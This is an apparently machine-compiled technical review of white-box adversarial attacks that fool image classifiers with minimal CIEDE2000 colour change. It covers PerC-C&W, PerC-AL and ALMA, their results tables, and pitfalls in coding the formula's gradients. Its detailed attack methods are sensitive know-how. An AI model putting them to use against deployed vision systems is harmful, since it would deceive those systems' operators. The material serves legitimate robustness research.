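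The CIE nevertheless recommends either CIELAB or CIEDE2000 for comparing two images shown side by side in the same medium and under the same lighting, and its report describes a way to analyse average differences. But Bando, Hardeberg and colleagues (2004), in *Predicting Visible Image Degradation by Colour Image Difference Formulae*, compared six photographs with versions adapted to a smaller range of colours and found no direct relation between the differences observers perceived and those calculated with ΔE76 or two more elaborate models. The bands are therefore useful for describing the difference between two colours, but an RMS below 1 does not place a whole photograph in the "imperceptible" band.

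### Penalties, budgets and projection

An attack has to keep C2 small while also making the classifier err. One way is to combine the two aims in a single quantity and minimize it:

C2 + λ × (classification loss)

The loss falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong answer. The attack leaves the classifier's answer correct if the weight λ is too low, and changes the colours more than necessary if it is too high. Since λ is not a colour difference, an attacker cannot set it from a visibility threshold. Zhao and colleagues search for a suitable λ for each image, with up to nine rounds of 1,000 steps. Rony and colleagues note that the best weight can vary by orders of magnitude between images and models.

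With a fixed budget, the attacker chooses the largest acceptable C2 in advance. For Lp norms, attackers usually enforce the budget by projection. After each step, they replace an image that exceeds the limit with the nearest one that meets it, which they can compute with one short formula. For an L∞ budget of 8, projection reduces a change of 13 to 8. For an L2 budget of 5, it halves a perturbation with a norm of 10.

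The images within a given C2 of the original also form a "ball", but its shape in RGB is irregular. The conversion from RGB to CIELAB is nonlinear and the CIEDE2000 weights depend on both colours, so halving an RGB change does not exactly halve ΔE00. The ball is narrower in directions where people notice small changes more easily, and these directions differ from pixel to pixel. The limit applies to all the pixels together, so the right correction for one depends on the others. No simple formula gives the nearest point on the ball's surface, so a computer has to search for it.

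Shrinking the whole perturbation until it fits the limit is easier, but it loses much of the advantage of a colour formula. Suppose an attack lowers the green channel of the saturated green pixel by 15 levels and raises its blue channel by 15, for a combined ΔE00 of about 3.5. Scaling the perturbation to meet a limit of 1 reduces both changes to about 4 levels. Moving to the nearest acceptable colour in RGB also reduces the green change to about 4 levels, but leaves the blue change at about 14.

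Zhao and colleagues' second attack is a minimum-distance search, so it needs neither the projection nor the fixed budget. While the classifier is still right, the attack changes the image to cause a misclassification. Once the classifier is wrong, the attack reduces C2. The image repeatedly crosses the decision boundary, and the attack keeps the misclassified version with the smallest C2.

Rony and colleagues instead use an augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty's weight as it runs. The weight rises while the classifier labels the image correctly and falls once it gets the label wrong. If the attack has found no error and is making little progress, a second parameter makes the penalty steeper. On ImageNet, the attack reached a median colour distance of 0.63 in 1,000 steps. A penalty attack that searches for λ reached 1.39 and ran the classifier about 5,600 times. Both figures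 come from the same code, so they are comparable.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) uses a related method to handle several constraints at once, with a separate multiplier and penalty for each. A limit on C2 could in principle be one of these constraints.

Comparing attacks at only one budget can mislead, even when the attacker uses a fixed budget. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied transfer attacks in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*. At an L∞ budget of 16/255, the stronger attacks looked worse on image quality. They then varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared the attacks at equal success rates. The stronger attacks scored better on almost all measures of image quality in this comparison, because they needed a smaller budget to succeed equally often. A minimum-distance search allows the same kind of comparison for C2,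 because it gives the success rate at every limit. The study's nine image measures did not include CIEDE2000, so its result may not hold for colour difference.

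## Minimizing CIEDE2000 while fooling a classifier

Zhao and colleagues built two white-box attacks that search for a misclassified image with the smallest possible C2. Both adapt attacks that minimize the L2 norm of the RGB change, so each can be compared with its RGB counterpart. PerC-C&W (for "perceptual color") replaces the L2 norm in the Carlini-Wagner attack with a colour distance. PerC-AL (for "alternating loss") follows the structure of DDN, a faster attack.

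### PerC-C&W: a colour penalty in the Carlini-Wagner attack

In their L2 attack, Carlini and Wagner minimize

‖x′ − x‖₂² + λ f(x′)

The first term is the size of the perturbation, and f measures how far the classifier is from giving the wrong answer that the attacker wants. For a targeted attack on class t,

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i and κ is the confidence margin. Suppose the target is "dog", with a logit of 3, and the highest other logit is 5, for "cat". Then f is 2, and the attack can reduce it by bringing the two logits closer together. If κ is 0, f stops falling once "dog" draws level, so the attack has no reason to push further. If κ is 20, f keeps falling until "dog" leads by 20. In an untargeted attack, f is the logit of the correct class minus the highest of the others, again with a floor of −κ.

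Carlini and Wagner chose this f after testing seven candidates. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the class the attacker wants. Its gradient is tiny near the original image, so λ has to be enormous for the attack to change the image at all. The gradient then grows steeply towards the decision boundary, and the same λ leaves the size term with almost no influence. Carlini and Wagner estimate that λ ends up about a million times larger than necessary.

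Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, but clipping them after every step can interfere with optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any real w, and search over w. To store the result in an 8-bit file, they then round each value to the nearest of 256 levels. Rounding can undo an attack that barely succeeded. When it does, they adjust single values by one level at a time until the attack works again. This never failed in their tests.

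PerC-C&W keeps f and the tanh substitution but uses C2 as the size term, so it minimizes C2 + λ f(x′).

The attack computes the gradient of C2 with respect to the stored pixel values by backpropagating through the CIEDE2000 formula, the CIELAB and XYZ conversions, and the sRGB decoding. Changes that the formula gives little weight, such as adding blue to a saturated green, increase C2 only slightly.

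The weight λ still has to be found by search. Carlini and Wagner found that the best choice is often the smallest λ that produces a misclassification, because it leaves the size term the most influence. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), Rony, Hafemann and colleagues found that the best values on handwritten digits ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Zhao and colleagues choose λ by binary search, with 3 rounds of 100 steps, 5 rounds of 200 or 9 rounds of 1,000. They optimize with Adam, which adapts the step size for each value, at a learning rate of 0.01.

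The search also needs a starting value. Zhao and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 and kept the one that gave the smallest average perturbation. Trying all five takes five times the stated budget, or up to 45,000 steps per image. In untargeted attacks at the two smaller budgets, the best starting value for PerC-C&W was 100, the highest they tried, so a higher one might have done better.

### PerC-AL: alternating between two gradients

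DDN, the attack by Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, avoids the search for λ. In each iteration it takes a step along the gradient of the classification loss and then rescales the whole perturbation to an L2 norm of ε. This norm starts at 1, grows by 5% if the classifier was still right and shrinks by 5% if it was wrong. The image therefore moves back and forth across the decision boundary, and one increase and one decrease together leave ε 0.25% smaller. A rate of about 5% lets ε fall within 100 iterations from 1 to the smallest possible change in an 8-bit image, which is one level in one value.

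DDN is a hard baseline to beat. With 100 iterations, it attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs in under 10 minutes, with a mean L2 norm of 0.38. The Carlini-Wagner attack took more than 35 hours and had a larger mean norm, 0.47.

Because rescaling also shrinks the parts of a perturbation that cost little in colour difference, PerC-AL replaces it with a step that lowers C2 directly. The attack starts from the original image with a perturbation δ of zero, and each iteration runs as follows:

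1. Check whether the classifier gives the wanted wrong answer for the current image.
2. If it does not, compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, scale it to an L2 length of αₗ, and change δ by that amount in the direction that makes the wrong answer more likely.
3. If it does, compute the gradient of C2, scale it to a length of α꜀, and change δ by that amount in the direction that lowers C2.
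4. Add δ to the original image, clip the values to between 0 and 1, and round them to 8 bits.

After the last iteration, PerC-AL returns the misclassified image with the smallest C2. Cross-entropy works well here, although it worked badly in the Carlini-Wagner objective. PerC-AL scales every gradient to a set length and never adds the classification loss to the colour difference, so the colour term still has an effect even if the loss becomes a million times steeper.

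When the saturated green pixel has G lowered and B raised by 15 levels, changing green by one level affects C2 more than fifteen times as much as changing blue by one level. A colour step therefore mostly reverses the green change.

Both step sizes shrink along a cosine curve during the attack. αₗ falls from 1 to 0.01, and α꜀ falls from 0.5 (0.1 in untargeted attacks) to 0.05. A 299 × 299 image has 268,203 pixel values, so a step of length 1, spread evenly, changes each value by half a level, and a step of 0.01 changes each by 0.005 of a level. Rounding δ itself would erase most of these changes. The published algorithm keeps δ unrounded between iterations, so small steps can accumulate into whole levels.

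### Perturbation sizes on 1,000 photographs

The main experiment used 1,000 photographs from the development set of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The photographs are labelled with ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the attacks tried to fool the Inception v3 classifier. Besides the Carlini-Wagner attack and DDN, Zhao and colleagues ran an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method. It takes steps of one level, runs 100 iterations at each L∞ limit, and raises the limit until it succeeds.

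Every attack succeeded on every image, so the comparison depends on the size of the changes. The table gives averages at the largest budgets, which were 9 × 1,000 steps for the two Carlini-Wagner versions and 1,000 iterations for DDN and PerC-AL. The L2 norms use pixel values between 0 and 1. The L∞ norms are evidently in 8-bit levels, since most exceed 1.

| Attack | Targeted: L2 | L∞ | C2 | Untargeted: L2 | L∞ | C2 |
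|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient sign | 2.51 | 1.59 | 317.96 | 1.94 | 1.02 | 255.92 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.36 | 0.41 | 3.74 | 54.17 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.79 | 0.56 | 6.58 | 33.00 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.65 | 0.32 | 4.11 | 46.51 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.10 | 0.51 | 8.92 | 26.62 |

In the targeted setting, PerC-AL's perturbations have about half the C2 of DDN's, but their L2 norm is 38% higher and their L∞ norm is more than twice as high. Compared with the Carlini-Wagner attack, PerC-C&W lowers C2 by 41% but raises the L2 norm by 33%. The untargeted results follow the same pattern, but all the image changes are smaller because any wrong label counts as a success.

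Dividing average C2 by average L2 gives the colour difference each attack produces per unit of RGB change. In the targeted setting, this ratio is between 124 and 136 for the three RGB attacks, 56 for PerC-C&W and 51 for PerC-AL. The untargeted ratios are similar, at 132 to 145 for the RGB attacks, 59 for PerC-C&W and 52 for PerC-AL. For the same L2 norm, the PerC attacks therefore produce less than half the CIEDE2000 colour difference that the RGB attacks do.

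These perturbations are larger than those of the other attacks, but still small. An L2 norm of 1.13 over 268,203 values is a root-mean-square change of 0.56 levels, compared with 0.40 for DDN. The L∞ norm of 17 measures only the largest change to any value in each image. Because values are rounded to whole levels, any value that changes must change by at least one level, so an image with an L2 norm of 1.13 can have at most 31% of its values altered.

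The number of iterations matters more for PerC-C&W than for the other attacks. With 3 rounds of 100 steps, its C2 is 150.44, only 6% below that of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and its L2 norm is more than double. PerC-AL reaches a C2 of 69.49 in 100 iterations, nearly the same as PerC-C&W after 9,000. With more iterations, PerC-AL's perturbation becomes smaller overall (its L2 norm falls from 1.30 to 1.13), but the largest single change grows (its L∞ norm rises from 11.98 to 17.04).

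### Larger margins of confidence

An adversarial image that has only just crossed the decision boundary is fragile, so attackers may want a larger margin to make the error survive compression or carry over to another classifier. Zhao and colleagues repeated the untargeted attacks with the required margin, κ, set to 20 and 40. When the wrong class leads the right one by 20 in the logits, the softmax function gives it about 485 million times the probability. PerC-C&W and the Carlini-Wagner attack include κ in their formulas. For the other attacks, the researchers counted an image as a success only once it reached the margin.

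| Average C2, untargeted | Just across the boundary | κ = 20 | κ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient sign | 255.92 | 375.74 | 576.06 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 54.17 | 159.00 | 241.92 |
| PerC-C&W | 33.00 | 90.86 | 136.22 |
| DDN | 46.51 | 150.68 | 238.37 |
| PerC-AL | 26.62 | 75.43 | 115.17 |

PerC-AL's relative advantage over DDN grows a little, from 43% to 50% and then 52%, while the absolute gap grows from 20 to 123. At κ = 40, the root-mean-square colour difference per pixel is about 0.8 for DDN and 0.39 for PerC-AL. PerC-AL can therefore reach that margin with about the same C2 as the Carlini-Wagner attack needs for a targeted error with no margin.

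DDN failed on 1.9% of the images at κ = 40 and the gradient sign attack on 0.1%. The averages cover only successful attacks, so if DDN failed on the harder images, its true figure would be worse than the one in the table. Zhao and colleagues give average RGB norms only for the attacks without a margin, so it is unclear how much larger the RGB changes are at κ = 20 and 40.

### Scoring an attack on the quantity it minimizes

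PerC-C&W and PerC-AL search for a low C2, so their low C2 values show that the search works, not that people overlook the changes. Similarly, the gradient sign attack limits L∞ and has the lowest L∞ norm, and DDN minimizes L2 and has the lowest L2 norm. The experiment gives no independent reason to trust any one of these as a measure of visibility.

Part of the result is not circular, though. For these images, C2 fell by half for a 38% increase in L2, so a perturbation that is nearly minimal in RGB can be far from minimal in colour difference. If CIEDE2000 had rated all the small RGB changes that fooled Inception v3 as large, an attacker could have lowered C2 only slightly, or only with far larger RGB changes.

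Low visibility is harder to achieve than a low C2. CIEDE2000 fits human judgments of ordinary colour pairs fairly well, but experimenters didn't choose those pairs to make the formula fail. Minimizing ΔE00 can favour changes whose visibility the formula underestimates. Its average error on ordinary pairs may therefore understate its error on images optimized against it.

Zhao and colleagues support the claim of invisibility with example images. They show photographs altered by all five attacks at κ = 40 and describe those from the colour attacks as "more visually acceptable". Zhao, Liu and Larson add two more sets in *Supplementary Material for “Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations”*. If readers can see a difference between two versions of a photograph, that is evidence about that photograph. But the researchers selected the images themselves and did not ask observers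 to compare them, so the examples cannot show how often a viewer would notice a change. Because the examples use κ = 40, they also provide little evidence about attacks with no margin, where all the perturbations except those of the gradient sign attack are much fainter.

PerC-AL also fell behind on CIEDE2000, its own measure. Rony and colleagues compared it with their own augmented Lagrangian attack and with a Carlini-Wagner attack that penalizes CIEDE2000, much like PerC-C&W. On an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, the median colour distance was 1.07 for PerC-AL, 0.80 for the penalty attack and 0.13 for the augmented Lagrangian attack. On a ResNet-50 trained to resist L2 attacks, the figures were 6.07, 1.64 and 1.34. PerC-AL did slightly better on this second classifier with 100 iterations (5.87) than with 1,000 (6.07). The penalty attack's lead over PerC-AL reverses the original result, in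 which PerC-AL beat PerC-C&W, but errors in the original code mean that this is not a clean test of the alternating method.

### Judging the attack by other measures

One way to avoid circular scoring is to use measures that the attack does not minimize. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *PGD-Imp*, did this for PerC-AL on 1,000 images from the same 2017 competition. They argue that an attack doesn't need special measures of perception if it crosses the decision boundary with as little change as possible. Their own attack uses the gradient sign with steps that start near zero and gradually grow. In the later iterations, it stops as soon as the rounded image fools the classifier.

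On ResNet-50, this attack succeeded on every image without changing any pixel value by more than one level. The table compares it with PerC-AL. LPIPS measures how different two images are by comparing the features that a neural network computes from them, and lower values mean more similar images.

| Untargeted attack on ResNet-50 | PerC-AL | PGD-Imp |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98.8% | 100% |
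| L2 norm | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) | 46.35 | 52.93 |
| Structural similarity (higher is better) | 0.9894 | 0.9988 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.0029 | 0.0003 |
| Running time | 4,085 s | 57 s |

The comparison may be unfair to PerC-AL. Li and colleagues ran it with its default settings, and its perturbations had an L2 norm of 2.05, four times what Zhao and colleagues reported for untargeted attacks on Inception v3. The difference could come from the classifier or from settings that did not suit the task.

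Some of these measures are also circular in the other direction. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, for example, rewards an attack that keeps RGB changes small. *Anti-I2V* (2026), which alters photographs in CIELAB to protect them from video generators, argues that its changes are less noticeable to people than the signal-to-noise ratio and structural similarity suggest, because both measures work in RGB. This argument favours the paper's own method, which had the lowest structural similarity of the six compared, although it did rank third on LPIPS.

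LPIPS is less open to this objection because it does not add up RGB errors, and Rony and colleagues cite evidence that it agrees with human judgments better than structural similarity does. The simple RGB attack still scores about ten times better than PerC-AL on LPIPS. The one-level limit is even stronger evidence, because a person cannot see a one-level change in ordinary viewing. When a white-box attack only needs to cross the boundary of an undefended classifier, RGB methods can already produce invisible changes, so a colour formula cannot make them any less visible.

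Li, He and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different method in *AdvAD*. Their attack adds very small changes over many steps, in a process modelled on how diffusion models generate images, and limits L∞ throughout. Against four classifiers, it succeeded on 99.9% of images with an average L2 norm of 1.34 and a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 49.74.

### Where a colour distance gains little

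These results fit Zhao and colleagues' expectation that using colour distance gains little when perturbations are small. They consider it most useful for high-confidence attacks, which need larger changes. The PGD-Imp comparison does not cover high-confidence attacks, because the attack stops as soon as the classifier errs. The best evidence for PerC-AL is therefore the results at κ = 20 and 40, which consist of C2 values and example images.

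The other limit is that neither the RGB attacks nor the colour attacks do well in smooth areas with little colour, such as an overcast sky or a concrete wall. Moving a 15-level change from the green channel to the blue one cuts ΔE00 to a seventh in the saturated green, but only to about two-thirds on mid-grey. On mid-grey, even the blue channel can change by only about two levels before ΔE00 reaches 1.

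Smooth areas make the problem worse because they have no texture to hide the noise. A colour attack can shift some of the change to saturated areas if they influence the classifier enough, but a mostly grey scene has too few of them. Zhao and colleagues tried adding a texture weight, which moves changes from smooth areas into busy ones, but they left for future work how to hide changes in smooth grey areas or avoid needing them.

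## Checking the formula and its gradients in code

CIEDE2000 is most troublesome to compute in grey areas, where colour attacks gain least. An attack needs both the correct ΔE00 for each pixel and the correct gradient. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, finds gradients by automatic differentiation, which takes the derivative of each operation in the calculation and combines these derivatives with the chain rule. A program can therefore return correct colour differences and still produce useless gradients. Rony and colleagues report that the PerC-AL code computed both the colour differences and their gradients incorrectly.

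### Where the derivatives fail

The last step in the formula takes the square root of a sum, u. The derivative of √u is 1/(2√u), which is infinite when u is zero, as it is for any pixel that the attack has not changed. The derivative of u is also zero there, so the program multiplies infinity by zero and gets NaN ("not a number"). ΔE00 has no gradient at this point because it rises from zero in every direction, like a cone from its tip.

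A single NaN in the colour gradient can ruin a whole PerC-AL step, because the attack divides the gradient by its overall length. If one of the 268,203 entries is NaN, the length is also NaN, and the division makes every entry NaN.

The usual fix is to add a tiny constant under the root or to set the gradient to zero for unchanged pixels. C2 allows a neater fix because it squares each ΔE00 before summing. A program can therefore add the values of u directly and take a single root at the end, and its gradient fails only when the whole image is unchanged.

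Greys also have no hue. The program computes the hue angle from a′ and b* with a function whose derivative divides by the square of the chroma, which is zero for a perfect grey. Chroma is a square root and the hue difference contains another, √(C′₁C′₂), so their derivatives also divide by zero there.

Rounded constants hide this problem in many greys. With the four-decimal conversion given earlier, pure white has a b* of about −0.01 instead of 0. Other light and mid greys are also slightly off zero, so the division works, but the program treats them as very faint blues. Pure black still fails because its a* and b* are exactly zero. A test image should therefore include black pixels as well as grey ones.

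The conversion to CIELAB can also give a NaN gradient at black. It uses a cube root for most values and a straight line for dark ones, because the cube root's slope is infinite at zero. But code that processes many pixels at once often computes both versions for every pixel and then discards one. At black, the discarded cube root still contributes infinity times zero to the gradient, which is NaN.

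Programmers commonly fix this in one of two ways. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.utils.color_util* adds a constant of about 0.0000001 (in single precision) before taking a fractional power. This keeps the slope finite, but the slope of a cube root can still reach about 14,000, while the straight line that should apply has a slope of 7.8. A conversion file on Hugging Face, *color space*, raises dark values to the switching point before applying the power. The discarded branch then has a harmless slope, and the pixel's result does not change.

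Rounding an image to 8 bits makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. The attack can compute the gradient on the unrounded image, or it can round the values but compute the gradient as if it had not rounded them. IQA-PyTorch uses the second method in its brightness conversion.

### Hue angles that wrap around

Hues of 359° and 1° are 2° apart, but simple subtraction gives 358°. The sine in the hue-difference formula corrects the size of this mistake but leaves the sign wrong, which matters only in the rotation term for blues. Simple averaging causes a larger error in the mean hue. It gives 180°, a green, when the mean should be 0°, a pinkish red. At a chroma of 60, this error reduces the hue weight SH from 2.19 to 1.88 and makes the hue difference count for 16% too much.

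Shifting the mean hue by 360° can change the computed colour difference, because the rotation term uses an exponential centred on 275° that does not repeat every 360°. For example, −85° is the same direction as 275°, but a program that used −85° would switch off the correction for blues. Sharma and colleagues point out that a literal reading of the formula's original journal description can give negative mean hues, while a literal reading of the CIE's report can give values above 360°. Most of the programs they found online computed the mean hue incorrectly.

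### Jumps in the formula itself

Even a correct program has to handle jumps in ΔE00, because the mean of two exactly opposite hues is ambiguous. As the difference between the hues passes 180°, their mean switches to the opposite side of the colour circle. Sharma and colleagues measured the resulting jump in ΔE00 and two smaller ones.

| What jumps | Size | Pixels affected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean hue, by 180° | ΔE00 jumps by less than 0.012 for colours within 1 CIELAB unit of each other, and by at most about 0.27 within 5 units | Near-greys that change to the opposite hue |
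| Sign of the hue difference | Up to 0.031 in the rotation term, for colours about 5 units apart | Near-greys that change to the opposite hue, mainly between pinkish and greenish |
| Rotation angle, where the mean hue passes 360° | 0.0003° | Pinkish reds |

Two of their test pairs show the first jump. In the first pair, both colours have a lightness of 50. One has an a* of 2.49 and a b* of −0.0010, which is a slightly pinkish grey, and the other has an a* of −2.49 and a b* of 0.0010, which is a slightly greenish grey. Their ΔE00 is 7.1792. The second pair differs only in the greenish grey's b*, which is 0.0001 higher at 0.0011. This moves the mean hue from 269.98° to 89.98° and lowers SH from 1.0404 to 1.0346. The hue difference before weighting is 7.469 in both pairs, so the lower SH raises ΔE00 by about 0.04, to 7.2195.

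Sharma and colleagues conclude that the jumps in CIEDE2000 rule out gradient-based optimization, which requires a continuous function with a continuous first derivative. Zhao and colleagues optimized the formula anyway, as did Rony and colleagues, and their attacks still found small colour distances. The jumps probably do little harm when perturbations are faint. A pixel can reach the opposite hue, where the jumps occur, only if the change is larger than its original chroma, so faint changes to saturated pixels avoid them. A one-level change to one channel usually moves a colour by less than 1 CIELAB unit, for which the jump is under 0.012. Larger changes, such as those for high-confidence attacks, are riskier. Sharma, Wu and colleagues (2004) report in *Mathematical Discontinuities in CIEDE2000 Color Difference Computations* that the jump "rises sharply" for colours more than 5 units apart.

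The main repair replaces the mean hue with the hue of one reference colour. This suits an attack, since the original image can serve as the fixed reference. Swapping the two colours then changes the result slightly, but a program can average the two results. A smoother function could remove the tiny jump at 360°. The sign of the hue difference is harder to repair, because using the absolute difference would require changing the rotation term. All these repairs depart from the standard, so anyone who optimizes an attack with a repaired formula should still report the final distances using the original one.

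### Checking values against known pairs

The CIE published ten worked examples with the formula. Sharma and colleagues found that several programs, including some from reputable sources and some of their own early versions, matched all ten and were still wrong. They therefore published 34 test pairs, including the original ten, and also provide all 34 as a plain text file.

Six of the pairs are saturated blues that test whether the program keeps the signs of the chroma and hue differences. The older formulas squared these differences, so programmers who adapt old code can easily drop the signs. A program that uses absolute values returns 1.00 instead of 2.04 for the first pair, but its results would be almost exactly right for colours other than blues.

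Ten more pairs test the hue angle and the mean hue close to grey, including the two on either side of the jump. Another four have large differences, between 19 and 32, so that nobody can mistake a coding error for rounding. Swapping the colours in every pair also tests the code, because CIEDE2000 must give the same result in either order.

Sharma and colleagues advise investigating even a mismatch in the fourth decimal place, since it may grow for other colours. Smaller mismatches can be legitimate. *CIEDE2000 implementation in JavaScript* gives a pair for which two widely used versions of the formula return 4.1622955 and 4.1622807. The tests should also run in double precision, because the pair with a ΔE00 of 7.1792 has hues exactly 180° apart, and a rounding error can put it on the wrong side of the jump there. *Validation of CIEDE2000 color-difference formula implementation using test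 data* (Lima, 2025) reports such a check on SkinOptics, a software library for skin colour.

The test pairs are already in CIELAB, so a program can pass all of them even if its conversion from RGB is faulty. The conversion needs its own test with known colours, such as the green (15, 240, 15), which should give a lightness of 83.16 and a chroma of 113.04.

### Checking gradients by changing one value

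Correct values are no guarantee of correct gradients, but the same program can supply a check. Increase one RGB value by a small amount h, decrease it by h, and compare the two colour differences:

slope ≈ [D(v + h) − D(v − h)] / 2h

Here v is the RGB value and D is the ΔE00 or C2 computed from it. The finite-difference estimate should agree closely with the automatic gradient. If h is large, the estimate averages the slope over too wide a range, and if h is very small, the estimate is mostly rounding error. Single precision stores a lightness of 83 only in steps of about 0.000008, so this check also needs double precision.

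Repeating the check with several values of h helps to identify jumps, because the estimated slope settles as h shrinks at an ordinary point but keeps growing at a jump. In the near-grey example, a step of 0.0001 in b* gives an apparent slope of about 400, and a step of 0.00001 across the same jump would give about 4,000. The automatic gradient would not show the jump, because it is calculated from the curve on only one side.

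The gradient at an unchanged pixel can pass this check by accident. On mid-grey, raising or lowering blue by one level gives a ΔE00 of about 0.6, so the two values cancel and the calculated slope is zero. An automatic gradient that someone has set to zero by hand then appears correct, although ΔE00 has no slope at that point. Measuring the slope separately in each direction reveals the sharp minimum. Zero may still be a sensible choice for the attack, since an unchanged pixel cannot get any closer to the original.

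The check should also cover black, white, light greys, saturated blues and pairs of colours with hues on either side of 0°. A test on randomly coloured pixels would rarely include the exact greys and unchanged pixels where gradients usually fail.

### The error in the PerC-AL code

Rony and colleagues state that the CIEDE2000 code released with PerC-AL gave wrong values and gradients, but they do not name the errors. A circulating copy of that code contains two mistakes that would fit their description. It includes a later user's edits, so it may not match the version they examined.

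One mistake is a wrong constant in T, the part of the hue weight that varies around the colour circle. The copy has cos(h̄′ − 39°) where the formula has cos(h̄′ − 30°). For the first test pair, this lowers ΔE00 from 2.0425 to 2.0213, an error of 1%. The effect is small for other colours too, because the wrong constant changes T by less than 0.03.

The second mistake can cause a much larger error. If either colour has an a* and b* of exactly zero, the copy leaves out the chroma and hue differences and counts only lightness. One test pair compares a perfect grey with a slightly greenish yellow of the same lightness. The correct difference is 2.3669, but the copy returns zero. Its gradient is also zero, so an attack would incur no penalty for adding the colour.

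In photographs, this mistake mostly affects pure black, because rounding gives most other greys a chroma slightly above zero. Raising the blue value of a black pixel from 0 to 15 gives a correct ΔE00 of about 5.9, almost all of it from chroma. The error could therefore matter in a night scene or a picture with a black border, but it would hardly affect a bright landscape.

The copy also measures C2 too early, before the colour step and before rounding to 8 bits, but saves the image that results from both. The attack may therefore fail to keep the best image it finds. Measuring the saved file again would give the correct distance, but it would not recover a better image that the attack had discarded.

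Rony's *Adversarial Library* has its own version of PerC-AL, and its CIEDE2000 code cites the notes by Sharma and colleagues. This version is a safer starting point for new experiments than the original code, provided it passes the same tests.

The error casts doubt on every C2 value in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, including those of the RGB attacks if the same function measured them. It doesn't affect the RGB attacks' RGB norms or success rates, because these don't depend on the colour formula. Wrong gradients may have weakened the colour attacks, and wrong values may have made their results look better or worse than they were. An error of 1% would not change the main finding, that the colour attacks roughly halved C2. The advantage could be smaller if the attacks made large changes to pixels whose colour the code ignored. Measuring the saved images again with correct code would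 show how large the advantage is.

### How ALMA searches for the smallest change

Correct gradients also make it possible to use better search methods. Rony and colleagues designed ALMA, their augmented Lagrangian attack, to work with any distance that has a usable gradient, including CIEDE2000. It minimizes

D(x + δ, x) + P(g, ρ, μ)

where D is the colour distance and g measures how far the classifier is from making an error. P is a penalty that increases with g. The multiplier μ is the slope of the penalty at the decision boundary, and ρ controls how quickly the penalty steepens while the classifier is still right.

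ALMA calculates g by subtracting the highest wrong logit from the correct one and dividing by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. With logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, g is (5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 0.4 for a picture of a cat. If dog rises to 5 and cat falls to 3, g becomes −0.4 and the attack has succeeded. g would be the same for a classifier whose logits were ten times as large, so one set of starting values can work for both.

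ALMA then repeats these steps:

1. Run the classifier on the current image and compute g and D.
2. If the classifier is wrong and D is the smallest so far, save the image.
3. At regular intervals, check for progress. If the attack has found no error and g has hardly fallen, increase ρ.
4. Find the slope of the penalty at the current g and move μ part of the way towards it.
5. Compute the gradient of D + P, change δ in the direction that lowers it, and clip the pixel values to the valid range.

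Suppose μ is 1 and the slope in step 4 is 2. If ALMA keeps 90% of the old value, the new μ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. The slope is above μ while the classifier is right and below μ once it is wrong, so the weight of the penalty rises and then falls.

A traditional augmented Lagrangian method solves a minimization problem for each value of μ before updating μ. ALMA takes only one step between updates, which makes it much faster. Averaging the old and new values of μ stops it from swinging widely when the image crosses the boundary.

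### Distances against ordinary and robust classifiers

Rony and colleagues tested the attacks on ImageNet photographs and on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. For each dataset, they used one ordinary classifier and two with adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist attacks by training it on attacked images. Each overall figure below is the geometric mean of the three classifiers' median distances. The penalty attack is a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that uses CIEDE2000.

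| Median colour distance | ALMA | Penalty attack | PerC-AL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, overall | 0.78 | 0.93 | 2.72 |
| ImageNet, overall | 0.63 | 1.39 | 3.42 |
| ImageNet, ordinary classifier | 0.13 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| ImageNet, trained against L2 attacks | 1.34 | 1.64 | 6.07 |

The overall ImageNet results imply medians of about 1.4, 2.0 and 6.2 for the remaining classifier, which also had adversarial training. ALMA therefore needed roughly ten times as much colour distance against the two adversarially trained classifiers as against the ordinary one. Adversarial training against L2 attacks evidently also helps against attacks that minimize colour distance.

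ALMA's advantage over the penalty attack depends heavily on the classifier. Its median distance is 84% lower on the ordinary ImageNet classifier, but only 18% lower on the one trained against L2 attacks. The overall medians of 0.63 and 1.39 do not show this difference. PerC-AL is well behind in every row, so beating the older attacks did not mean it was close to the smallest possible colour change.

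These distances are not on the same scale as the C2 values of Zhao and colleagues, as changing a single pixel confirms. Raising the blue value of one mid-grey pixel by one level gives a ΔE00 of about 0.6. If ALMA's median of 0.13 were a C2 value, it would be smaller than the value for that one change in an image of 50,176 pixels (Rony and colleagues cropped their ImageNet photographs to 224 × 224).

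Neither of two obvious conversions explains the gap. PerC-AL's average C2 of 26.6 for 299 × 299 images corresponds to about 20 at the smaller size. Rony and colleagues' median of 1.07 for PerC-AL on the ordinary classifier would correspond to a C2 of about 240 if it were a root-mean-square difference per pixel, or 107 if they had divided the colour differences by 100. The right factor cannot be worked out from the published results, because the classifiers and the code also differed, and one paper reports means while the other reports medians. A distance of 0.63 on an unknown scale does not show whether a person would see the change, and the visibility bands for ΔE00 do not apply to it.

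## Choosing a simpler limit: CIELAB distance or changes to colour alone

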